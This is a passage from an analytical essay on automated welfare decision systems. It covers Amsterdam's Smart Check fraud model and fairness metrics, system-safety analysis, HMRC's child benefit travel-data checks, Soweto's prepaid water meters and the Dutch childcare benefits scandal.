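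Smart Check, like a British model that screens requests for benefit advances, did not itself refuse anyone. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, describes how one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would decide. Still, an investigation can delay money that a household needs immediately.

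The model used 15 inputs to give each application a risk score, and flagged those above 0.56. The inputs included earlier benefit claims, assets, income, housing and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so staff can see how much each input contributed to the score.

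Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). These were a poor guide because the model was trained to predict which cases staff had labelled "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If staff had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn to flag that group too often. Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, adds that over half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Its journalists had unusual access to the project. They wrote their own tests, and the city ran them on its confidential data.

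### What welfare recipients said

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. They cut the number of inputs and dropped age in response to its comments, but the members objected mainly to the whole idea. In March 2022 the members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

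Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 70 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the rest. It flags 21 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, so 82 per cent of its flags are wrong. The city went ahead, and could answer that it was looking for errors of every kind, which are more common than fraud, and that its caseworkers already flagged many applications wrongly.

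### Why the model could not be fair by every measure

The team tried the first version on recent applications and had experts investigate the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged men more often than women, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

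| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants (*false positive share*) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of people with nothing to investigate (*false positive rate*) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (*false discovery rate*) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

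A model usually can't satisfy all these measures at once. In any group, let p be the *base rate*, the share of people who do have something to investigate. Let TPR be the share of those people whom the model flags, and FDR the false discovery rate. Right flags make up p × TPR of the group. There are FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) wrong flags for every right one. Multiplying the two gives the false positive share, and dividing that by the 1 − p who have nothing to investigate gives the false positive rate:

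FPR = TPR × FDR/(1 − FDR) × p/(1 − p)

If two groups have the same true positive rate and false discovery rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. For example, two groups might each have 100 people, of whom 60 should be investigated in the first group and 40 in the second. A model finds half of these people in each group, and a third of its flags are wrong in each. It makes 30 correct flags and 15 wrong ones in the first group, and 20 correct and 10 wrong in the second. It has therefore wrongly flagged 15 of the 40 people who should not be investigated in the first group (37.5 per cent), but only 10 of 60 in the second (16.7 per cent). To bring both rates to 25 per cent, it would have to make 10 wrong flags in the first group and 15 in the second. If its correct flags stayed the same, a quarter of its flags would then be wrong in the first group and 43 per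 cent in the second.

The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model flags no one wrongly. Otherwise, the equation rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. The equation therefore does not prove Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

Amsterdam's base rates did differ, with 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others having something to investigate. These figures come from dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate, which gives the share with nothing to investigate (53 and 40 per cent), and subtracting the result from 100 per cent. But they depend on the judgments of city staff. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the difference comes from those judgments, and none of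 the four measures would reveal it.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. In the standard version of this technique, a case counts for more if its combination of group and outcome is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated. If half of all past cases had something to investigate, but 60 per cent of the non-Western ones did, each non-Western case with something to investigate would count as 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 of a case, and each one with nothing to investigate would count as 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. In the weighted data, non-Western applicants would be no more likely than others to have something to investigate.

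The correction worked on the measure the city had chosen, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also found the model 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off, and that the city would struggle to detect this.

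In mid-2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. This time Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the first version's bias in both cases. It was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The model sent more people to investigation than caseworkers had, and was barely better at picking out the applications that needed it.

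Some of this was a fault in the specification. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will flag too many people when few applicants are suspicious. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved that problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain. One possible explanation is that the people who applied in 2023 differed from those in the old files, so weights that balanced the old data overcorrected in the new data.

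Chance may have contributed too. If half the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them (both illustrative figures), a gap of 22 per cent means that it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A model that treated both the same would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven by chance. A pilot of this size could easily have been too small to show whether the model treated men and women differently.

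The team faced roughly this problem. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted perhaps 12 more months to work on it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city had spent about €500,000, and paid another €35,000 for Deloitte.

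Lighthouse Reports points out in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that Amsterdam had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI. The city then went back to using caseworkers, a choice that Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called "a bit like no decision". The city's own analysis had shown that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, but nobody had tried to correct their bias as systematically as the AI's.

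### Which faults a better specification cures

A better specification fixes a fault when people agree on the right result and the operator already has the facts needed to produce it. The early payday met both conditions, because nobody defended the result and the system held the date of every payment. Johannesburg, however, had no count of the people on each plot. It could have asked account holders to declare the number, but some would have overstated it, and checking their claims would have cost money and turned away some who were telling the truth.

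In Amsterdam, people disagreed about what the system should achieve. Some definitions of fairness require wrongful investigations to be spread evenly across groups, while others require flags to be equally reliable for every group. Choosing between them means choosing who should bear the errors, which can't be settled by rewording the specification. No set of weights would have satisfied the Participation Council, because it did not want the city to score applicants at all. Even when people agree on a measure of fairness, the result depends on whom the model is tested on, so a model that passes on last year's applicants can fail on this year's.

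Prepaid meters are closer to the payday case than to Smart Check. A ban on cut-offs above 40 °C is short and easy to check against weather records. British smart meters already have a non-disablement calendar, so adding the ban would not be a big technical change. Older keypad meters would need a temperature sensor or have to be replaced. It is harder to settle who pays for the electricity a household uses on a hot afternoon when it has no credit, and somebody has to agree to pay before the answer can be written into the specification.

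## The case that harm comes from how and where a system is run

People have to carry out a specification with the staff, data and time they have. Engineers in the field of *system safety*, who study accidents, argue that serious losses can begin at this stage, in systems where every part meets its requirements. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the field's leading theorist, explains in the *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions between components can cause an accident even when no component has failed.

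Her argument depends on the difference between reliability and safety. A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires. Safety is the absence of losses such as injury or death, and it depends on how the components work together. For example, if a family's prepaid credit runs out during a heatwave after the shop that sells it has closed, they can be left without cooling until morning. A more reliable meter would not help them, because the meter subtracted correctly and the shop closed at its usual hour.

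### Hazards and controls

The method starts from the losses people want to prevent and works backwards. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. An electricity company can't control the weather, but it can stop its meters from cutting off the power in extreme heat, so "power off above 40 °C" is a hazard. Engineers turn each hazard into a constraint, such as keeping the power on above 40 °C, and decide who or what will enforce it.

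To find out how a system might break a constraint, they examine its controller, which is the program or person (or both together) that takes the actions. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out four things a controller needs:

- a goal, including the safety constraints
- a way to act on the system
- a way to observe the state of the system
- a model of how the system behaves

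A prepaid meter uses a switch to cut off power when the credit runs out. Its only model of the household is the credit balance, so it operates the same way on a hot day as on a mild one. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when a controller's model does not match reality.

Roel Dobbe, who studies public-sector algorithms at Delft University of Technology, thinks AI researchers have focused too much on the model itself. One of his examples is software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust it until its predictions are unbiased by some measure, but if officers keep making more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, developers will train the next version on those arrests.

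Dobbe also applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. In his analysis, the system acted on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and had no model of what a false accusation does to a family. He argues that if officials had included that effect, they would have seen that families needed a proper way to contest the accusation.

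Two more of Leveson's lessons apply to benefits offices. Staff usually make mistakes because of their working environment, so blaming them leaves the cause in place. Safeguards also tend to erode, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs. Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of the field, concluded that this drift towards higher risk is predictable, so an organisation can watch for it.

### Why a fair or safe model is not enough

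Some researchers on fairness in machine learning have reached a similar conclusion. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as courts, and that engineers go wrong when they treat it as a property of software. They describe five traps:

| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out the people who act on the output | A bail model treats racial groups alike on paper, but judges follow its advice for some defendants and not for others |
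| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it does not suit | French engineers designed generators for West Africa without considering how villages would share them or pay for the power |
| Formalism | Reducing fairness to a formula | Software turns a US guideline on hiring into a fixed 80 per cent threshold, although the law also asks whether the employer's test was relevant to the job |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Judges who see a score for dangerousness may start to give rehabilitation less weight |
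| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer is a piece of technology | A team improves a model of who will miss a court date without asking whether missing court is mostly a sign of poverty |

Amsterdam's Participation Council in effect warned of solutionism when it asked the city not to score welfare applicants at all. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite experimental evidence for the framing trap in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. A large pilot gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so its suggestions could not help many jobseekers, however good they were.

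*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies the same reasoning to language models. An email that asks someone to open an attachment may be innocent or criminal depending on what is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To be sure of never helping a fraudster, the developer would have to stop the model from writing emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, adds that some safety measures belong in the model, and that deciding which takes skill. For a benefits agency, the useful part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is its point about missing information. A record that a parent flew out of Heathrow and did not fly back doesn't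 show whether the agency will use it to start a check or to stop the family's money.

### Whether context can explain anything

This kind of explanation may seem impossible to refute, because every system has staff, deadlines, letters and managers, so an investigator can find something in the context to blame after any accident. Dobbe's account of the Dutch scandal is open to this objection because he already knew the outcome. Selbst and colleagues quote the sociologist John Law's warning against adding the social "as an explanatory afterthought".

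Defenders of system safety reply that their method makes them commit themselves in advance. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists its four steps, in which analysts define the losses and hazards, map who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could lead to each.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, concede that people usually can't foresee every accident in such a system, but argue that a thorough analysis can prevent whole classes of accident. For example, a shipbuilder can fit lifeboats without knowing why a ship might sink.

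Leveson distinguishes four ways in which a control action can go wrong. Suppose a tax authority plans to suspend child benefit for parents who seem to have moved abroad. Before it stops a single payment, it can write down what each error would mean:

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| No suspension when there should be one | A parent who has emigrated keeps receiving money |
| Suspension when there should be none | A family living in the UK loses its payment |
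| Suspension at the wrong time | A family loses its payment before it can answer |
| Suspension that lasts too long | A family that has proved its case still goes unpaid |

Each error needs a control, such as a second source of data, a warning letter or a time limit. If this explanation is right, there should be cases in which an operator knew of a hazard and had a control for it, but the control lapsed and the harm increased. The UK's recent child benefit checks come close to testing this.

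### A pilot that suspended payments first

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 they receive £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Parents must normally live in the UK to qualify, but after a claim for a newborn HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child is 16. HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million to fraud and error in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of what it paid out. One of the main causes is parents moving abroad without telling HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes HMRC's attempt to find these parents.

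The Home Office holds details of passengers that airlines submit before each flight. HMRC sent it the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the data recorded intended travel, including trips that were later cancelled, and that the pilot used no ferry or train records. The Home Office advised that the data alone could not establish where anyone lived.

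HMRC therefore added a control in which experienced staff looked up each person in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), and dropped the case if the parent had evidently kept a job in the UK. For the rest, HMRC suspended the payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and then asked for proof of residence. Anyone who did not reply lost the benefit.

Between March and December 2024 HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and found 2,245 of the claims (61 per cent) ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other child benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrongful payments. It also estimated that a full programme would prevent about £14 of fraud and error for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government normally expects.

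The other 1,411 people were entitled to the payments HMRC had suspended. HMRC nevertheless took the high share of ineligible claims as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments first.

### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC had planned to run the full programme with experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading a payroll record takes some judgment, because there may be gaps in pay or a foreign employer, and HMRC thought this too complicated for newcomers. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end.

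HMRC also lengthened the letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to confirm people's rights under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. The new letter had 14 pages and over 70 questions, and HMRC did not test it. HMRC can't say how many claimants received this version, but believes that most did.

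The third change was unplanned. The pilot had searched for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office now searched the previous five years. The proportion of claimants with a match had stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun.

No single official was responsible for the programme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of moving the payroll check. In its equality assessment, HMRC had foreseen that some eligible families would face enquiries, and described the effect on them as a "small additional administrational burden".

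### What happened to claimants

The rollout began in August 2025 with 200 to 400 new enquiries a week, and by late October HMRC was opening over 5,000 a week. As in the pilot, it suspended payments before claimants could respond. HMRC says that staff made each suspension by hand and that it used no automated decision-making. If so, the programme was not strictly an automated gate, but without the payroll record, staff had much less evidence to judge from.

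The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023. Two years later, HMRC wrote to say that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments. He had flown in and out of Heathrow, and he worked at Tesco. A search limited to the previous 12 months would not have included that holiday, and a check of his payroll record would probably have shown that he was back in the UK.

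A mother in Belfast lost her payment after she flew to Italy and came home through Dublin. Nobody checks UK passports at the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return. HMRC asked her for three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, later told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had opened enquiries on 826 people in Northern Ireland. Of these, 744 (90 per cent) were eligible.

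Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them, although people tend to think of these disasters as freak accidents. The child benefit case fits this pattern on a smaller scale. The gaps in the Northern Irish travel data were documented, and HMRC knew of the hazard because it had designed the pilot around it. HMRC also had a check that caught many of the errors, but dropped it because it was short of trained staff.

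### What 61, 54, 38 and 39 per cent mean

HMRC and the National Audit Office have published four different figures for the share of claims that were ineligible. They differ partly because they divide by different things:

| Share | Stage | Calculation | What the denominator includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Pilot | 2,245 ÷ 3,656 | Enquiries opened, after the payroll check had removed 527 people |
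| 54% | Pilot | 2,245 ÷ 4,183 | Those enquiries plus the 527 people |
| 38% | Rollout, April 2026 | 9,010 ÷ 23,794 | All enquiries, including 628 still undecided |
| 39% | Rollout, July 2026 | about 9,300 ÷ 23,700 | Closed cases only |

Comparing 61 per cent with 39 per cent exaggerates the decline, because the first figure excludes people whom the payroll check cleared and the second includes them. The National Audit Office compares 54 with 38. It is also fair to exclude these people from both figures. A late payroll check cleared 5,327 people in the rollout, and without them the share is 9,010 ÷ 18,467, or 49 per cent. About half of the apparent drop from 61 to 38 therefore comes from when HMRC did the payroll check.

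HMRC attributes the lower rate in the rollout to its decision in the autumn to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to prove. The count of ineligible claims may still be too high, because it presumably includes people who were entitled to the benefit but never answered the letter. After some claimants asked HMRC to reconsider, the count fell from about 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July.

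Of the roughly 23,700 people whose cases HMRC had closed by then, about 14,400 were eligible. The National Audit Office's press summary says "over 8000", apparently because it leaves out the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also suspended.

The pilot gives a baseline for estimating how much of this harm the changes caused. In 1,411 of the pilot's 4,183 matches, or 34 per cent, HMRC suspended payments to people who turned out to be eligible. At that rate, it would have suspended payments to about 8,000 eligible people from 23,794 matches. It actually suspended payments to 14,400, so the changes may account for about 6,400 of them. The true figure is probably lower, because the easier standard of proof explains part of the difference.

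More than half of these suspensions would therefore probably have happened even under the pilot's process, with experienced staff and the payroll check in place. They resulted from HMRC's rule to stop payments before making enquiries, which better-trained staff would also have followed. System safety covers this too, as a control action at the wrong time, but the fault is in the specification, and HMRC could have corrected it before the pilot began.

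### Who lost most

Neither HMRC nor the National Audit Office has reported any results by income, so the case is much better evidence that families were wrongly excluded than that the system harmed poorer families more. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children loses about £180 in a four-week suspension, until HMRC pays it back. That is 15 per cent of a monthly income of £1,200 and 4.5 per cent of a monthly income of £4,000. If utility is logarithmic in income, the poorer family loses about 3.5 times as much well-being that month.

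It is hard to guess which kind of family was more common. The checks affected people who had booked flights, and many of the poorest families can't afford to travel. HMRC later added a check to remove people who had opted out of payments because of the tax charge on high incomes. But The Detail points out that a payroll check doesn't help people who are self-employed or living on benefits. Those with no payroll record still have to send in their papers, and they include some of the families a delay would hurt most.

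The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC analyse how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups of claimants. This analysis would help HMRC choose whom to check, but it would not show which claimants suffer most when HMRC is wrong.

### HMRC's defence and the restart

HMRC's first rollout found about 9,300 ineligible claims, and HMRC estimates that it saved around £60 million before costs. HMRC had assumed first-year savings of £128 million, but £60 million is still a large sum for a programme that checked fewer than 24,000 people.

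It also changed its approach within two to four weeks of the problems emerging in mid-October 2025. It ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments of those it found eligible.

Even so, according to the weekly figures, HMRC opened about 9,800 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October, roughly two-fifths of the total, and did not stop until the end of the month. By December it had confirmed that 12,800 people were eligible, but the other 1,600 or so had to wait until 2026.

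HMRC notes that complaints stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. This is weak evidence that the harm was small, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated. HMRC also handled over 22,500 calls about the checks, and it could not tell the National Audit Office the average time families had waited for their payments to resume.

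HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a different process. Families now have a month to reply, and their payments continue during that time. HMRC again checks payroll records at the start. The Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. HMRC now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. At first it opened only 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. It raised the limit to 100 a week in late April.

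By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks contrasts with 39 per cent in the first rollout. But the payroll check now removes people before HMRC opens an enquiry, so the fairer comparison is with 49 per cent, which shows no clear improvement. The rate may still rise, because ineligible cases take longer to close. In November 2025 they made up only 8 per cent of closed cases. The main benefit to families is that an eligible parent who answers in time no longer misses a payment, and this does not depend on the rate.

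Because of the new safeguards, Marks expects the programme to save less than the £350 million the government estimated in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is working with the Home Office on proposals that include searching a longer period for absences. It promises not to open enquiries about absences that ended before the claim began, or to investigate people twice for the same absence. Those safeguards would prevent some of the errors that the five-year search produced in 2025. But HMRC would again be widening the search to meet a savings target, and Rasmussen found that safeguards are most likely to weaken under that kind of pressure.

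## The case that the harm follows from the operator's purpose

Critics of automated welfare would start with that savings target. In their view, public bodies build these systems to collect money, cut spending or discourage claims, and accept that poor people will suffer. A missing exception or a dropped check explains only how the harm happened in a particular case. An operator that gains from strict enforcement will be slow to look for the harm and even slower to pay to fix it.

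Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, makes this case in *Automating Inequality* (2018), which draws on interviews with families, caseworkers and officials in three places. In Indiana, a private contractor replaced much of local caseworkers' work with call centres and online forms. From 2006 to 2008, the state turned down over a million applications for food stamps, health cover and cash benefits, 54 per cent more than in the previous three years. One common reason was "failure to cooperate", which could mean a single missing document. Eubanks compares such systems to nineteenth-century poorhouses, which offered relief on terms harsh enough to keep people away.

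Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, applied the argument to whole governments in his 2019 report on the digital welfare state. He drew on official visits to countries including the UK and the US, and on submissions from governments, academics and campaigners. He found that new technology often came with smaller budgets, narrower eligibility and tougher penalties. He blamed governments rather than the technology, arguing that they could have used the same tools to raise poor people's living standards but had chosen to look for fraud and savings.

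Harm that follows automation does not prove that anyone wanted it. Indiana's governor had promised to cut waste and fraud, but he also cancelled the contract in 2009, and the state then sued the contractor. What an operator wrote beforehand, which results it counts, and what it does once it knows about the harm are better evidence of its purpose.

### Prepaid water in Soweto

Antina von Schnitzler, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in Soweto, gives evidence of what officials wanted from prepaid meters. In the 1980s many township residents refused to pay rent and service charges in protest against apartheid. Her book *Democracy's Infrastructure* (2016) recounts how South African engineers developed prepaid meters while the authorities were looking for a way to make residents pay. A household can refuse to pay a bill, and its neighbours can stop the crew that comes to disconnect it. A prepaid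 meter needs neither, so in her view it turned a political dispute into a technical matter. In *Citizenship Prepaid* (2008) she argues that the officials who brought prepaid water to Phiri also wanted residents to learn to measure and budget their use.

Prepaid meters later helped to bring electricity to millions of South African homes, so their origin does not show what every later operator wanted. In *The case of Johannesburg water*, Bond and Dugard, who support the Phiri residents who sued the city, add evidence from the city's rules and prices. In richer suburbs with ordinary meters, a household that didn't pay its bill received a final demand, 14 days to agree on instalments, and then a further notice. In Phiri, the meter stopped the water as soon as the credit ran out.

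The city also changed its prices in a way that hurt small users. In 2003 it raised the price by 32 per cent for the seventh to tenth kilolitre (1,000 litres) a household used in a month, and lowered it by 2 per cent for the eleventh to fifteenth. Bond and Dugard calculate that the increase cancelled most of what poor households had gained from their 6 free kilolitres. The price changes are stronger evidence of the city's purpose than the meters are, because a city that wanted only to stop leaks and waste had no reason to put the steepest increase on modest use.

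The article opens with a fire in Phiri in March 2005. Neighbours fought it with water from a prepaid meter until the credit ran out, and two children died. The water pressure had been too low to help much from the start, so the cut-off may not have changed the outcome. But the meter had no way to keep water running in an emergency.

### Inconvenience as a way to cut spending

A government can also save money without changing anyone's entitlement, by making a benefit harder to claim. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, call this *administrative burden* in their 2018 book of that name. They divide it into three costs:

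- learning costs, such as finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies
- compliance costs, such as filling in forms, collecting documents and travelling to an office
- psychological costs, such as stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's own affairs

HMRC's 14-page letter with over 70 questions imposed all three burdens on families who had taken a holiday. Herd and Moynihan argue that politicians often choose such burdens deliberately, because a cut made through paperwork attracts less opposition than a cut in the law. They contrast this with the US retirement pension, which requires little of pensioners because the government keeps their earnings records.

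Some economists defend inconvenience as a way to direct money to those who need it most. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser set out the argument in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). Suppose a benefit is worth £60 and claiming it takes five hours. A person who could earn £30 an hour would lose £150 in earnings by claiming, so they don't claim. A person who could earn £8 an hour would lose £40 and still gain £20, so they do. The benefit therefore goes to the lower earner without anyone checking incomes.

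With no queue, each person would receive £60. With the queue, the poorer person still receives £60 but loses £40 of her time, so she gains only £20. If the government also gives her the £60 it saved by deterring the other person, she gains £80. The defence therefore depends on what the operator does with the savings, because the queue leaves her worse off if the treasury keeps them.

It also assumes that claiming is a greater burden for better-off people. That may be true of a queue, but a complicated form can be harder for someone who reads poorly, has no computer or is ill. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) examines who gives up applying for US disability benefits. It studies the closure of 118 Social Security field offices, where staff help people to apply. It compares areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose office would close later, which helps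 to rule out the possibility that areas with closures differed from other areas anyway.

Applications fell by 10 per cent after a closure, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 per cent, and the effect lasted. If 1,000 people had applied before the closure and 500 had succeeded, 900 would have applied afterwards and 420 would have succeeded. If inconvenience had deterred people at random, 450 would have succeeded, and the number would have been closer to 500 if it had mainly deterred people who did not qualify. Some of the missing 80 may have applied and failed because nobody helped them with the evidence.

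The falls were largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey. The study did not examine why officials closed the offices, but its results mean that an operator can no longer assume that the people who give up are the ones who need help least.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

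The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the critics' best case, because parliament later questioned ministers and officials under oath about what they had known and intended. The main account is the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

The Netherlands introduced an allowance for childcare costs in 2005. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, and parents pay the rest of the cost. While the law was being prepared, the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office had so many payments to make that it should operate like a machine, and that exceptions would get in the way.

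Whenever officials found a fault, such as a missing signature or a contribution that the parents had not fully paid, they could cancel the allowance for the whole year and demand all of it back. Suppose childcare costs €11,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents pay €700 of the remaining €1,000. They have paid for 97.3 per cent of the care, so under a proportionate rule they would keep the same share of the allowance and repay about €273. The "all or nothing" rule allowed officials to demand the full €10,000, which the parents had already spent on childcare.

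This rule caused distributive harm: the allowance was larger for families on lower incomes, so the poorest parents generally received the largest demands.

No law clearly required the benefits office to be so strict. In 2009 the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, advised the office that it could reduce the allowance in proportion and should judge each case on its merits. He called the strict option only "arguable". The office chose that option because it regarded the parents as frauds, and defended its choice in court. The Council of State let the practice stand, and officials then took its rulings to mean they had no other choice.

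### The drive against fraud

In 2013 the Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. The government responded with more checks on all benefits. The benefits office used a risk score to choose which applications staff would check by hand, and staff could ask those applicants for more documents. The model that produced the score was trained on past correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality had been discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018.

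The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup the sum every year by reducing incorrect awards. Its managers worked to meet this condition until 2019, so they had a target for money saved but no comparable target for reducing wrongful refusals to families.

A separate team looked for childcare agencies that organised fraud. When the team suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop the allowance of every parent who used it, sometimes without warning. Senior officials discussed an "80/20 approach", which assumed that 80 per cent of the parents were in the wrong and 20 per cent were innocent. The Dutch House of Representatives found no figures to support that ratio. In one case the office kept pursuing parents after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at their agency.

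Parents who couldn't repay could ask for a plan based on what they could afford, and normally owed no further instalments after two years. The office refused this to anyone it suspected of malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay the whole sum in 24 equal monthly instalments (€417 each on a debt of €10,000) and could lose their car or home if they fell behind. The office applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a random sample and judged 94 per cent of the labels unjustified by current standards, in some cases because nobody had recorded a proper reason. A 2016 memo proposed applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. The inquiry could not establish whether the office adopted the proposal.

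The inquiry concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The Venice Commission (2021), a European body of constitutional experts, also found failings in every branch of government, but thought the country's legal safeguards had eventually worked. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry criticised the Council of State for continuing to approve the rule after its disastrous effects had become known. The court had apologised in 2021. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Update Datakluis* (2026) disclosed a store of at least 64 million unsorted files that officials had not searched when they supplied information to parliament, so more information may yet emerge.

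### How much was due to the model

Popular accounts often blame an algorithm for the scandal. According to the parliamentary inquiry, staff checked the applications that the algorithm selected, and the State Advocate had seen room in the law for officials to act proportionately. A University of Antwerp summary says instead that the algorithm stopped the allowance automatically when it found the slightest mistake, and that the law barred officials from acting proportionately. The inquiry is more reliable on the law because it had access to sworn testimony and internal documents, but it is less helpful on the algorithm because its remit excluded risk profiles.

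A simple formula separates the parts. For a parent who has made a small mistake:

expected loss = chance of a check × chance that the check finds the mistake × amount reclaimed

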